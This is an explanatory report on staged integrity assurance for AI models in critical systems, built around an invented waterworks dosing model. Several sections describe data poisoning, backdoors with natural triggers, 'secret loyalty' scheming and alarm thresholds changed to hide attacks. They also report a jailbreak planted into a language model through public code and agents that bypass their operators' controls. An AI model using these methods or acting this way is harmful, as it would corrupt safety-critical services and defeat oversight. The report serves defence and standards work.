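# Staged assurance levels for the integrity of AI models and data in critical systems

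## What integrity means for a learned model in a critical system

A critical system, such as a power grid, waterworks, railway or nuclear plant, is one whose failure can injure people, damage the environment or interrupt an essential service. Operators have begun to use machine-learned models, programs whose behaviour comes mostly from patterns in past data rather than from rules a programmer wrote. Integrity assurance means showing, with evidence another party can check, that a model and its data are what the operator approved and that nothing has corrupted them. In a staged scheme, the evidence an operator must produce grows with the harm that a corrupted model could do.

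Engineers already grade the safety of control equipment and the security of industrial networks on numbered scales. No standards body appears to have published such a scale for the integrity of learned models as of October 2026. Banerjee and Aarne (2026) similarly observe in *AI Integrity* that developers of the most advanced general-purpose models have a framework from the research organisation RAND for protecting model weights from theft, but no equivalent that defines security levels for integrity. They focus on large models that governments use. The models inside a pumping station are often far smaller, and their operators have little existing guidance to adapt because current AI standards mostly assume an office computing environment.

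### Operational technology and its layers

Operational technology (OT) means the computers and devices that monitor or control physical equipment. A water company's pump controller is OT, while its payroll server is ordinary information technology (IT). The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is taking comments until 30 November on a draft of its *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2026). The guide's examples range from industrial control systems to transport and building automation, and the new revision adds water and wastewater to the sectors it introduces. A mistake in OT can affect physical equipment, for example by opening a valve, whereas a wrong number in payroll produces a wrong payslip that someone corrects the next month.

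Engineers commonly describe an operational technology (OT) installation with the Purdue Model, which numbers its layers from 0, the physical equipment, to 5, the corporate network. Measurements travel up the layers and commands travel down. The main public account of where AI fits among these layers is *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), voluntary guidance that the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote with eight other agencies, from seven countries in all. Newer US documents may use "super intelligence" or "SI" because an executive order of 29 September 2026 told federal agencies to write it in place of "AI". According to Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As “Super Intelligence” And Signals Potential Federal Legislative Changes*, the new term covers the same technologies.

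| Purdue level | What sits there | AI uses that CISA and its partners list |
|---|---|---|
| 0: field devices | Sensors, and actuators such as pumps and valves | Source of data for training models and for spotting large deviations |
| 1: local controllers | Programmable logic controllers (PLCs) and remote terminal units, which regulate one process automatically | Small pre-trained models for local anomaly detection, load balancing and keeping a known safe state |
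| 2: local supervision | Control-room screens and the supervisory systems behind them | Early signs of equipment faults, with an alert to the operator |
| 3: site-wide supervision | Systems for the whole site, including the historian, a database of past readings | Predicting maintenance needs; recommendations to operators |
| 4 and 5: business networks | Corporate IT | Language models and AI agents for workflow; analysis of exported OT data |

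The list includes both established and potential uses, so it shows where models can be used but not how many are in use. Most models at levels 0 to 3 are predictive, and most at levels 4 and 5 are language models. Most entries are anomaly detection or maintenance advice. Forecasting appears elsewhere in the guidance, where CISA and its partners mention vendors whose devices have built-in models that predict grid frequency. The list has no separate row for setpoint control. A setpoint is the target value a controller is set to maintain, such as a temperature or pressure, and the closest entry to a model that chooses setpoints is load balancing at level 1.

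For safety, where the output goes matters more than the layer. A person judges advice before acting on it, but a value that a model writes straight into a controller takes effect at once. The agencies urge caution with such "active" systems because a problem can escalate before operators notice it. A 2026 survey by the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, provides some evidence of how common these systems are. As Help Net Security reported in *AI has ended the assumption that an obscure OT device is a safe one* (2026), 37% of organisations had deployed or were piloting AI for OT automation, production optimisation or process control. Among AI deployments already in operation, 26% could write data or commands back to control systems, mostly through a cloud connection. Respondents were unsure about another 26%.

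The unsure group is more troubling, because an operator who does not know whether a model can move a valve has no basis for deciding how much evidence that model needs. These installations typically involve an AI platform, a cloud host and an automation vendor, and the survey found that no single party documents whether the combined system can send commands to the plant.

### A waterworks as the running example

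The waterworks described below and all figures about it are invented. The water sector is a reasonable choice because attackers have recently struck hundreds of water systems in at least 12 US states, according to *Cyber experts call on CISA to create mandatory federal OT rules* (Greig, 2026).

The works adds chlorine to kill germs. Too little leaves germs alive, and too much makes the water harmful to drink. A model on a level 3 server uses sensor readings of flow, turbidity (cloudiness), temperature, and remaining chlorine to propose a dose every 5 minutes. A PLC uses the proposal as its setpoint for running the dosing pump, unless an operator overrides it. The model makes 288 proposals a day, too many for anyone to review individually. Staff retrain it every month on the works' own records.

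Two features of the plant limit the damage a bad proposal can do. Water takes 40 minutes, or eight dosing intervals, to reach the first customer after dosing, though this delay helps only if somebody notices a wrong dose in time. A hard-wired electrical circuit with no connection to the model or its software also stops the pump from exceeding a maximum dose, but it does not prevent a dose that is too low.

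### Integrity and its neighbours

CISA and its partners use "safety" only for functional safety, which concerns death, injury, and damage to equipment, property or the environment. They use "security" to mean protecting the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information and of the systems that handle it. The hard-wired limit at the waterworks is a safety measure, and it works whether an attacker or a software bug caused the excessive dose. A password on the model server is a security measure, but it doesn't protect against a model that doses badly because its developers trained it badly.

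Following NIST, the agencies define integrity as guarding against improper modification or destruction, which includes authenticity and non-repudiation (the person who made a change cannot later deny it). Banerjee and Aarne apply the idea to AI and say a system has integrity if nobody has tampered with the model weights, the training data, or the infrastructure for training and running the model. For a critical system, integrity means that nobody has changed the model, its data or its surrounding software without authority, and that nothing has corrupted them.

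Integrity differs from accuracy, though people easily confuse the two. Accuracy is how close the model's outputs come to the right answers. Suppose a new farm upstream changes the chemistry of the river. The waterworks model now receives readings unlike anything in its training data, and its doses get worse, an effect engineers call drift. The model is less accurate, but its integrity is intact because every file is still exactly what the operator approved. A model can also lack integrity and still be accurate. One with a backdoor, meaning hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular input is present, can score well whenever that input is absent.

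A robust model keeps giving acceptable outputs when its inputs are noisy, unusual or chosen by an adversary. *Concept Note* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026), a NIST plan for a guide to trustworthy AI in critical infrastructure, stresses "adversarial robustness" without defining it, but one of its examples conveys the idea. In that example, developers harden a plant monitoring system against adversarial input, and staff watch for conditions outside the verified range. If slime on the turbidity sensor makes the waterworks model get the dose wildly wrong, the model lacks robustness, even though nobody has altered it.

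Confidentiality fails when a thief copies the weights. Dosing continues as before, but the thief can now study the model to find inputs that mislead it. Availability fails when the server stops and no proposal arrives. This failure is visible, so the works can fall back on conventional automation or manual control. A loss of integrity may give no sign, because the server still runs and the proposals arrive on time and look like those of the week before.

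### What a model release contains

To ask whether a model has changed, an operator must first settle what counts as the model. The file of weights is too narrow an answer. The useful unit is the model release: everything that fixes the deployed model's behaviour. For the waterworks the path from readings to dose looks like this:

```
dose = g( f( p(x), w ), s )        w = train( D )
```

Here x is the set of raw sensor readings, p the preprocessing code, f the model with its weights w, and g the final rules with their thresholds and settings s. The weights come from training on data version D. A change to any of these can change the dose for the same water.

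- The weights w are the numbers that training produced. Different weights give different doses for identical readings, and replacing one file is enough to bring that about.
- The data version D is the exact set of records behind the weights. Editing those records does nothing to the model in service. It takes effect at the next monthly retraining, through the new weights.
- The preprocessing code p turns raw readings into the scaled numbers that the model expects, often by subtracting an average and dividing by a typical spread. Say the February release scales temperature with an average of 8 °C and a spread of 2 °C. Water at 8 °C becomes 0. If the January code stays on the server, with its average of 6 °C, the same water becomes 1, which the February weights treat as water at 10 °C. The weights are correct and the doses are wrong.
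- The thresholds and settings s include the target for chlorine remaining in the water and the largest step allowed between two doses. Lowering the target from 0.5 to 0.3 milligrams per litre lowers doses across the board, and it takes one edit to a configuration file.

The release also includes any software library whose new version could change the outputs. For a language model, it includes the standing instructions and the randomness settings as well. CISA and its partners note that engineers usually build randomness into these models, so the same input may produce different responses. An operator therefore cannot confirm that a release is unchanged just by replaying old inputs and comparing answers. The release does not include the sensors. A badly calibrated chlorine probe leads to bad doses even when the release is intact, and operators need instrument checks to find the fault.

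### Unchanged since approval, or clean from the start

"Integrity" can mean two things, and a release can have one without the other. In the narrow sense, a release has integrity if it is identical to the one the operator approved. In the broad sense, it has integrity if it is free of hidden corruption from any stage, including data collection. Two cases at the waterworks show the difference.

Suppose someone with access to the historian edits last winter's records so that cold, cloudy water appears to have needed less chlorine than it did. This is poisoning, which means altering training data so that the trained model behaves wrongly. Staff retrain the model on the edited records and test it on a portion they had set aside. That portion contains the same edits, so the errors look normal and staff approve the release. Nobody changes it afterwards, so it keeps its integrity in the narrow sense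 and passes every daily comparison with the approved copy, although in the broad sense it was already corrupt when staff approved it. Controls that prevent changes to the release will preserve the fault. Inspecting the finished files more closely may not reveal it either, since, as Banerjee and Aarne put it, poisoned examples can leave "no obvious fingerprints in the final system".

An engineer who is unhappy with the approved model retrains it at her desk on the last two weeks of data and copies the new weights to the server on a Friday evening. The average error falls by a third. In the narrow sense, the release has lost its integrity, however good the results. In the broad sense, it may still have integrity, given that her data were sound and she meant well. Banerjee and Aarne's definition is stricter here, because it covers any secret or unauthorised modification that could compromise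 the model's behaviour. Her change could do so. The data were from June and included no cold water, so the lower error is little evidence of how the model will perform in January. If an engineer can replace the weights without anyone's approval, so can an intruder with her password, and in either case the operator would see an unapproved file and a model that seems to work.

Neither sense of integrity contains the other, so an operator needs both, and they require very different evidence. A computer can check in seconds whether two releases are identical, but a match is only as trustworthy as the approval behind it. Freedom from hidden corruption can never be fully confirmed. Confidence in it grows with records of where the data came from, tests by people who did not build the model, and limits on who could have interfered. Because this evidence accumulates gradually, it can be graded in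 assurance levels.

Retraining complicates this further, because each of the waterworks' twelve releases a year needs its own approval, after which the narrow comparison starts again from a new baseline. CISA and its partners advise operators to keep refining models with new OT data. This is sensible against drift, but it also means that bad data in the historian can enter a new release every month and be approved with it. A model that adjusted its own weights between approvals would be even harder to vouch for, because after the first adjustment it would no longer match any approved copy.

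## How models and their data lose integrity

Edited records in the historian can corrupt a model release, and the waterworks is exposed to several other risks. A supplier can deliver a corrupted model. Someone can interfere with the software that trains the waterworks' own model, replace the stored weights or change a line in a settings file. A sensor can feed false readings to an unaltered release. Each of these can also happen by accident, and a technician's mistake can lead to the same wrong dose as an intruder's edit. The routes differ most in which checks they get past, because a low test error, a matching file and a quiet alarm panel are each evidence about a different part of the path from old records to today's dose.

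### Sabotage and subversion

Banerjee and Aarne divide attacks on integrity by their purpose. Sabotage makes a model perform worse, while subversion gives it a behaviour that serves the attacker. They describe three forms of subversion: a systematic political bias, a backdoor that responds to a trigger, and a "secret loyalty", in which the model schemes for the attacker without needing a trigger. They think current models lack the ability to scheme like this but may soon acquire it.

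The distinction also fits a dosing model that turns four readings into a number well, except that such a model cannot hold political views or scheme. A sabotaged release doses erratically in all conditions, while a subverted one doses correctly for most of the year but too low when the water is cold and cloudy. A release that always doses 5% low resembles the case of political bias, because anyone who tests for the fault will find it.

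Banerjee and Aarne consider sabotage fairly easy to detect because benchmarks and performance monitoring expose it, but this holds only if the benchmark is clean. The works' test records come from the same historian as its training records, so tampering there could corrupt both. Even if the error visibly rises, staff may attribute it to drift and retrain the model on the same bad records.

The usual vocabulary for these attacks comes from a NIST taxonomy, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), which sorts attacks on predictive models by the stage of learning, the attacker's goal, what the attacker can control and what the attacker knows. An "availability" attack can mean poisoning that makes a model too inaccurate on all inputs to use, even though the server is still running. An "integrity violation" forces the model towards the predictions the attacker wants.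 Sabotage corresponds roughly to availability attacks, and subversion to integrity violations. For the waterworks, both count as a loss of integrity. The taxonomy does not cover accidents.

NIST (2026) released a draft of a new edition on 9 November and is taking comments until 18 December. The draft focuses on agentic systems, which are models that act through other software, and adds an index of attacks on them. In the table below, the accidents are illustrations, and the classes come from the 2025 edition, which has a full chapter on predictive models like the one at the waterworks.

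| Where corruption enters | Accident | Attack class used by Vassilev and colleagues | Routine check that can miss it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | A probe reads high all winter | Data poisoning | Test error on records from the same source |
| Purchased model | The supplier ships the wrong version | Supply-chain model poisoning | Acceptance test on ordinary inputs |
| Training pipeline | A library update changes a default | Poisoning through control of source code | Inspection of the data |
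| Stored weights | A restart loads last month's file | Model poisoning | Monitoring that the server is running |
| Settings and thresholds | A typing error | None that fits well; closer to ordinary computer intrusion | Comparison of the weights file alone |
| Live sensor data | Slime on a turbidity sensor | Evasion | Comparison of the whole release with the approved copy |

### Training data

The waterworks model learns from sets of readings, each paired with a label, which is the dose that turned out to be right for those readings. The training software calculates the label from the chlorine left in the water 40 minutes later. Suppose the probe that measures remaining chlorine reads 0.1 milligrams per litre too high from November to February. The winter records then overstate the remaining chlorine, so the labels are too low and the next release of the model underdoses in cold water. The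 effect is the same as if someone had deliberately edited the records. Test error stays normal because the same probe supplied the test labels. Comparing laboratory samples with the historian's records would expose the fault.

Deliberate poisoning can degrade a model on all inputs, but Vassilev and colleagues point out that ordinary accuracy figures usually reveal this. They call targeted poisoning, which changes the model's answers on only a few chosen inputs, "notoriously challenging to defend against". An attacker can also poison a whole group of similar inputs, such as all those from cold and cloudy water. Researchers have found that this requires little knowledge of the model and a small number of bad records, in proportion to the size of the group. They have also proved that any defence against it has limits.

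The arithmetic at the waterworks shows why an average hides this kind of damage. Say cold, cloudy water accounts for 2% of the year, or about 2,100 of 105,000 records. A poisoned release misses the right dose by 0.30 milligrams per litre in those conditions and by 0.05 the rest of the time:

```
average error = 0.98 × 0.05 + 0.02 × 0.30 = 0.055 mg/L
```

That is 10% above the normal error of 0.05, and few engineers would delay a release because of it. If the attacker also altered the test records, the average would not change.

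Who could do this depends on where the data come from. The works' own staff, contractors with remote access and any intruder who obtains their passwords can alter data in its historian. Anyone who can publish on the public internet can add to the text that developers use to train language models. Batzolis, Drosatos and colleagues (2026), in *A Security-Oriented Lifecycle Model for Large Language Model Systems*, also count people who label data among the insiders, since they can corrupt a record as they create it. They also warn that an attacker can alter the provenance records that are supposed to show where data came from. An operator who relies on these records therefore needs to protect them too.

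The closest research to a plant setting concerns models that watch sensor signals for signs of a cyberattack. Operators often retrain these detectors on recent operating data because a plant's normal signals shift over time. Vassilev and colleagues summarise work in which an attacker makes the signals during retraining resemble those of corrupted sensors. The detector learns to treat these signals as normal and later misses a real attack. The research shows what an attacker could do and does not record an intrusion, but it is directly relevant to the waterworks, which retrains every month for the same reason. Retraining less often would give an attacker fewer opportunities, but the model would be slower to reflect changes in the river.

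Drift makes other faults harder to find. It causes a model's error to rise, as some kinds of poisoning do. The routine response is to release a new version, which replaces the model that investigators would want to examine.

### Purchased models and the training pipeline

A supplier's employees, or anyone whose data or software the supplier used, could corrupt a model before an operator buys it. Batzolis and colleagues separately consider intermediaries, such as the sites that host models for download and the maintainers of software libraries, because they control files on their way from developer to user. Later updates are a further risk because they often install automatically, without review, through a channel the operator already trusts.

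Their account covers only language models, but much of it applies to any bought component. They cite a finding that some models appear harmless before they are quantised but behave differently afterwards. Engineers often quantise a model, storing its weights with fewer digits, so that it runs on cheaper hardware. An acceptance test of the full-size model at the supplier's premises is therefore poor evidence about the compressed copy in the plant. The supplier's digital signature does not solve this problem, because it confirms only where the file came from, not what the model learned.

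A bought model can harm the server that loads it, even if its predictions are good. Nathanson, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *AI Bill of Materials and Beyond*, explain that certain file formats can contain code that runs as soon as a computer loads the model. An intruder could then use the server to reach the settings or the historian.

The waterworks trains its own dosing model, so it also has to trust its training pipeline: the code, libraries and computers that turn records into weights. Suppose a routine library update accidentally changes how the software fills gaps in the records, and missing turbidity readings become zero. Zero turbidity means perfectly clear water, so the model learns the wrong dose for those moments. Every record in the historian is still correct, so inspecting the data reveals no error. The new weights also match the approved copy, because staff approved them after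 the model had been trained on the false zeros.

A malicious change can be harder to detect. Vassilev and colleagues describe research in which an attacker interferes with the random numbers used during training to lower the model's accuracy on chosen kinds of input. Training normally involves chance, so two runs without interference can produce different weights. An engineer who repeats the training and gets a slightly different model can't tell from that alone whether someone has interfered. The people who could make such a change include staff with access to the training server and the maintainers of any library it uses.

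### Stored weights, settings and thresholds

Once staff approve a release, its files sit on a server where someone can edit, replace or damage them. Nathanson and colleagues list silent edits to weights, altered configuration files and adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that change how a model behaves. In a trial with GPT-OSS-20B, an openly available language model, they changed one byte of the stored model. The loading software rejected the file because its hash, a short fingerprint computed from the contents, no longer matched the recorded one. The trial covered one altered file in one model, but comparing hashes does not depend on the type of model. It would detect the same edit to the dosing model's weights if the works has recorded the right hash and somebody runs the comparison.

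Without that comparison, daily operation does not reveal the edit, and the test report still describes the file as it was before. A restart in July that loads the weights from January can go unnoticed in the same way.

Banerjee and Aarne give direct tampering with weights a lower priority than poisoning. If an attacker adds random noise to the weights, the error jumps, and a developer can see the jump by comparing the model with snapshots saved during training. They worry more about someone training a poisoned model separately and replacing the real one with it. Their view of noise assumes that the developer saves snapshots and records the error at each one. A utility that keeps only the current weights might mistake the jump for drift.

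Settings deserve more attention than they usually get in work on machine learning. The chlorine target at the waterworks is one example, and an anomaly detector's alarm threshold is another. Suppose a detector gives each minute of operation a score from 0 to 1 and raises an alarm above 0.80. If someone changes the threshold to 0.98, most alarms stop. The weights still match the approved file, and the detector's test results stay the same if the test software uses its own copy of the threshold. Anyone with permission to edit the settings file could make this change without knowing anything about machine learning.

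Ease of access also affects which attackers an operator should expect. Banerjee and Aarne rank states as the likeliest attackers and consider insiders and terrorist groups moderately likely. They largely set aside criminals seeking money, because corrupting an advanced model takes a lot of skill and pays less than theft or ransomware. That reasoning fits large general-purpose models better than it fits a pumping station. Changing a threshold takes little skill, and a utility that can no longer trust its dosing might well pay the attacker to learn what had changed.

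AI agents whose goals differ from those of their developers can also compromise integrity. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* reports ten voluntary practices for incidents in which agents act without instruction and bypass their operators' controls. The practices are for developers who train and evaluate advanced models. A utility's narrower concern is that an agent on the business network with permission to write to the historian could corrupt training records without anyone intending it.

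### Live sensor data

A model can give a dangerous answer even when nobody has altered any part of the release. Suppose slime on the turbidity sensor makes cloudy water appear clear. The reading is normal for a dry summer day, so it triggers no range alarm, and the model doses for much cleaner water than is in the pipe. A comparison with the approved release does not reveal the fault. The false readings also go into the historian. If nobody marks them as bad, the next monthly retraining uses them as training data, which corrupts the model's weights.

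False sensor data worried power engineers long before utilities had much interest in machine learning. Liu, Ning and Reiter set out the modern form of the problem in 2009, in work on state estimation. This is the calculation that grid operators use to work out voltages and power flows across a whole network from a limited set of measurements. The software finds the state that fits the measurements best and then looks at how much disagreement is left:

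```
r = ‖ z − h(x̂) ‖
```

Here z is the set of measurements, x̂ is the estimated state of the network, and h(x̂) is the set of readings that state would produce. A single broken meter gives a reading inconsistent with its neighbours', so r is large and the software flags bad data. Liu, Ning and Reiter showed that mutually consistent false measurements can shift the estimate without increasing r, so the software does not flag them.

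At a waterworks, for example, one meter shows 100 litres a second entering a junction, and two others show 60 and 40 leaving it. If all three read 10% low, they show 90, 54 and 36, and the sum still balances. The pump then adds enough chlorine for 90 litres to every 100, so each litre gets a tenth less than it should. To cause this error, an attacker would need to control all three meters or the network that carries their readings. A technician who calibrates all three against the same faulty reference meter would cause the same error. Adding more meters helps only if they do not share the fault.

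State estimation is a conventional calculation, but a learned model that takes the same measurements has the same weakness. Vassilev and colleagues use "evasion" for attacks that alter a deployed model's inputs to change its answer. Much of the research concerns tiny, carefully computed changes to images, but real attackers seem to use cruder methods. In one case Vassilev and colleagues cite, researchers examined 4,600 web pages that a commercial phishing detector had marked as uncertain and found 100 adversarial examples, made with simple tricks such as cropping and blurring images. If attackers on plants behave similarly, which is a guess from a very different setting, an operator should worry about crudely falsified readings before mathematically optimised ones.

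Live data can also activate a backdoor by supplying its trigger. In the usual research setting, the attacker must therefore influence both the training data and the later inputs. A plant model may be easier to exploit because the trigger can be a natural condition, such as cold, cloudy water. An attacker could corrupt the training records in summer, and the backdoor would activate when the water next became cold and cloudy, without any tampering with the live inputs.

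### How many bad records are enough

According to Banerjee and Aarne, Souly and colleagues found that 250 malicious documents were enough to put a backdoor into language models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. This suggests that an attacker needs a roughly constant number of documents rather than a fixed share of the training data. A bigger dataset would then not protect the model by diluting the poison, and it would make the malicious documents harder to find by sampling.

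Banerjee and Aarne also cite a study of 24 models by Bowen and colleagues, in which larger language models learned malicious behaviour from small amounts of poisoned data more quickly than smaller ones. They conclude that larger models are more vulnerable. Bowen's result supports this directly, while Souly's supports only the weaker claim that size offers no protection in models of up to 13 billion parameters. The suggestion that a few hundred documents could poison a language model of any size goes beyond the range tested.

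Inspecting the data first does not reliably remove poisoned examples. In Phantom Transfer, another experiment that Banerjee and Aarne describe, a language model failed to filter them out even after the researchers told it how the attack worked and what behaviour it produced.

These findings apply directly to an operator who uses a language model for maintenance advice, but much less to the model that sets the chlorine dose. A document can hold thousands of words, while a record at the waterworks is one row of readings, and the works produces 250 rows in less than a day. A large language model can also store an odd response to a rare phrase without changing its other answers. A simple formula with five adjustable numbers cannot, because records that push it towards low doses in cold water also make its doses less accurate in other conditions, and the added error may reveal those records.

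Smaller models can also be backdoored. Vassilev and colleagues report successful backdoor attacks on software that classifies files as malicious or harmless. The attacks targeted neural networks, random forests, gradient boosting and support vector machines, using three datasets. A utility might choose any of these methods for a forecasting or fault-detection model. Other researchers have designed poisoning attacks against linear regression, one of the simplest learned models. So an operator can't rule out poisoning just because a model is small. The result on groups of similar inputs is a better guide to the number of records needed than the figure of 250. If that number grows with the size of the group, rare conditions take the fewest bad records to corrupt, and they also contribute least to the average error.

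Differences in access also limit the comparison. Anyone can try to place text where a language-model developer will collect it, although Banerjee and Aarne stress that an attacker can't be sure the text will survive filtering or have the intended effect. The waterworks' historian is not public, so an outsider first has to break in or falsify a sensor. Once inside, however, the attacker finds a small dataset, a fixed retraining schedule and possibly no filter.

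### The record of real incidents

Vassilev and colleagues consider poisoning difficult in the real world because the attacker needs some control over training, but they describe several documented cases. In 2016 Microsoft released a chatbot called Tay on Twitter and took it down after users poisoned it in less than 24 hours. At about the same time, attackers sent millions of emails to try to skew Gmail's spam filter so that later malicious messages would get through. On VirusTotal, a service that classifies suspicious files, someone submitted many near-copies of one family of ransomware to make the service misclassify it. The attackers relied on the fact that all three systems kept learning from new material after release. The waterworks model also learns from new data every month, but that data comes from the works' own records rather than from the public.

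Attacks on live inputs have happened on a larger scale. ID.me, a company that verifies identities for US state agencies, counted more than 80,000 attempts to fool its face checks in the second half of 2020. People wore masks or presented deepfakes or pictures of somebody else, none of which required access to the company's model.

Banerjee and Aarne say that in 2025 a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator planted text in public code repositories, that the Chinese language model DeepSeek R1 learned from it, and that users could then bypass the model's safety restrictions. The account they cite lists Pliny as a co-author, so the claim rests at least partly on the attacker's own word.

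None of these incidents took place in a working plant. Stuxnet and Triton, which Banerjee and Aarne mention as examples of sabotage by states, did reach industrial equipment, but they attacked conventional control systems rather than learned models. The absence of an attack on a plant model from these examples is weak evidence that such models are safe, because an attack could go unrecognized. A poisoned dosing model might cause only a few weeks of low chlorine, which operators would probably attribute in the shift log to the probe or the river. Unless the plant had kept the old release of the model and the records behind it, nobody could later establish the cause.

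## What an assurance level measures

An operator who wants to grade protection against these accidents and attacks could borrow from at least five existing scales. All have numbered levels, but they measure different things: tolerable failure, the strength of an attacker, the depth of an inspection, the trustworthiness of a build record, or how hard a model is to steal. A component can reach level 3 on one scale and have none of the protection that another scale measures.

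### How often a safety function may fail

Engineers grade protective equipment with the safety integrity levels (SILs) of IEC 61508, a standard from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). This equipment performs safety functions, which bring a process to a safe condition or keep it there. At the waterworks, the hard-wired circuit that caps the chlorine dose performs a safety function. In the standard, "integrity" refers to how likely a safety function is to work when needed, and has nothing directly to do with tampering.

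IEC calls a safety function "low demand" if it has to act no more than once a year. Its level then depends on the average probability that it fails dangerously when it has to act. For the circuit, a dangerous failure would let an excessive dose through.

| Safety integrity level | Probability of dangerous failure on demand | In words |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | Between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10 |
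| 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | Between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 |
| 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | Between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 |
| 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | Between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000 |

A level 2 circuit that had to act once a year would fail, on average, once in 100 to 1,000 years. For functions that act more often or continuously, IEC counts dangerous failures per hour instead. The draft third edition of IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025) sets lower limits of 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures per demand and 10⁻⁹ per hour for a single system. IEC regards these as the best that relatively complex equipment can currently achieve.

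The second edition, published in 2010, is still current. Voting on its successor closes on 13 November 2026 (IEC, 2026), and The 61508 Association, an industry group, expects publication in early 2027 (*Standards Development*). The new edition clarifies how the standard applies to AI. The 2025 draft covers "class I" algorithms, which existing safety methods can handle, but covers "class II" algorithms only in combination with extra requirements from ISO/IEC TS 22440. It makes no similar provision for class III, although a SIL can still apply to the hardware that runs such an algorithm.

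A SIL belongs to a complete safety function, from sensor to pump, so a supplier cannot sell a model with a final SIL. IEC does not prescribe which level a function needs, so operators have to work that out from the hazard. Even a well-chosen SIL indicates only how reliably the circuit stops an overdose, whatever the cause, and does not show whether someone has replaced the model's weights.

### Which attacker a system should withstand

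The IEC 62443 series covers the security of industrial control systems and defines four security levels. Schneider Electric's *IEC 62443 Standard*, a page of product documentation, explains that each level corresponds to an attacker with particular skills, motivation, means and resources. Level 1 concerns casual or accidental violations, such as the engineer who copied her own weights to the server. Level 2 concerns deliberate attacks with simple means. At level 3 the attacker has sophisticated means and knows industrial systems, and at level 4 the attacker also has extensive resources and strong motivation, as a state might.

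Engineers who use the series distinguish between target, capability and achieved levels. They first divide a site into zones (groups of equipment) and conduits (the communication paths between zones). According to IEC, a risk assessment then determines the target level for each zone and conduit. The capability level is what a product or system can provide if staff configure it properly. The achieved level is what the installed system provides.

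Suppose the risk assessment sets a target of 3 for the zone that contains the dosing model, and the works buys server software with a capability of 3. If the installer then leaves the same password on every account, the achieved level could be 1, even though the software met the target. A certificate would not show this, because part 3-3, which contains the technical requirements for whole systems, covers only capability levels and not target or achieved levels (IEC, 2019).

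Part 3-3 has changed little since IEC (2013) published the version that a standards catalogue still listed as the current international edition this March. Part 4-2, which sets the requirements for individual components, is under revision in Europe, where the standards body CENELEC drafted an amendment in February, *EN IEC 62443-4-2:2019/prAA:2026* (2026).

### Inspections, build records and theft

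The Common Criteria, which ISO and IEC publish as ISO/IEC 15408, are rules for evaluating the security of IT products. Their seven evaluation assurance levels describe how closely an evaluator has examined a product. At level 1 the evaluator mainly tests the product's functions. Level 4 includes a review of the design and some of the source code, and level 7 requires mathematical proof about the design. Evaluators also attempt more demanding attacks at higher levels, but they always assess the product against a document that lists its security claims. If a supplier of signing devices claims only that nobody can extract the key, a high level is good evidence for that claim but doesn't show which files an employee signs with the key.

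SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) grades the record of how someone built a piece of software. At build level 1, a record exists. At level 2, a hosted build service creates and signs it, which makes later forgery harder. At level 3, the service also isolates each build and keeps the signing key out of reach of the build's own code. For the dosing model, such a record could show which script and data version produced the weights. If someone had edited last winter's data in the historian before training, the works could hold an accurate level 3 record of training on poisoned data.

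RAND (2024) proposed five levels for protecting the weights of the most advanced AI models against theft. They rise with the attacker:

- Level 1 should stop most amateurs.
- Level 2 should stop most opportunistic attacks by professionals.
- Level 3 should stop criminal syndicates and insiders.
- Level 4 should stop most standard operations by leading state-sponsored groups.
- Level 5 should stop most of the top-priority operations of the most capable states, and RAND considers it unachievable at present.

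To construct the levels, RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts and compiled 38 ways of stealing weights. They estimated how feasible each one was for each class of attacker, on a scale from 1 to 5. They generally placed a defence at the lowest level where the corresponding attackers scored above 1. The scores are rough summaries of expert opinion, and the experts disagreed most about the strongest attackers.

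RAND's levels do not cover poisoning or other threats to integrity, but some of its measures would help against them, including level 3's frequent comparison of systems with an approved baseline. Other measures make it harder to copy a file but do less to prevent someone from changing it. At level 4, hardware limits how fast data can leave the weight store, which is effective when the weights fill terabytes and a thief needs all of them. But an attacker may need to send in only a few bytes to corrupt a model, and the dosing model's weights might be small enough to email despite the limit.

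| Scale | What the level describes | Levels | Edition | What the highest level would leave open at the waterworks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IEC 61508 | Tolerable failure of a safety function | 1 to 4 | 2010; third edition in preparation | Whether anyone has changed the model |
| IEC 62443 | Attacker to withstand | 1 to 4 | Part 3-3, 2013 | Whether the model was sound when staff approved it |
| Common Criteria | Depth of evaluation | 1 to 7 | 2022 | Anything outside the product's stated claims |
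| SLSA build track | Trustworthiness of the build record | 0 to 3 | Version 1.2, 2025 | Whether the training data were true |
| RAND | Attacker to withstand, for theft of weights | 1 to 5 | 2024 | Poisoning and unauthorised edits |

### Can a safety ladder measure attacks?

SILs are an attractive model for an integrity scale. Plant engineers already use them, and a probability seems more precise than a description of an attacker. An operator might therefore set a tolerable probability of running a corrupted model, add protections until the calculated figure was low enough, and read off a level. The calculation depends on three premises:

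- Failures occur at a stable rate.
- Engineers can estimate that rate.
- Protections fail independently, so engineers can multiply their failure probabilities.

These approximations are reasonable for worn relays. They can also work for some accidents involving a model release, since the works could count how often a restart loads the wrong file, but a deliberate attack undermines all three.

A relay corrodes at much the same pace whether or not anyone wants to harm the town, but the rate of attacks depends on what people want and know. The chance that an intruder replaces the dosing weights may be close to zero for years and then jump when somebody publishes a flaw in the remote-access software, although nothing at the works has changed. Attackers can also try again. RAND's feasibility scores describe a single operation, and its researchers note that the overall chance of success rises if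 many attempts are likely. If each attempt had a 5% chance, the chance of at least one success in 20 independent attempts would be:

```
1 − 0.95²⁰ = 0.64
```

Real attackers learn from their failures, so the 5% would not stay fixed either.

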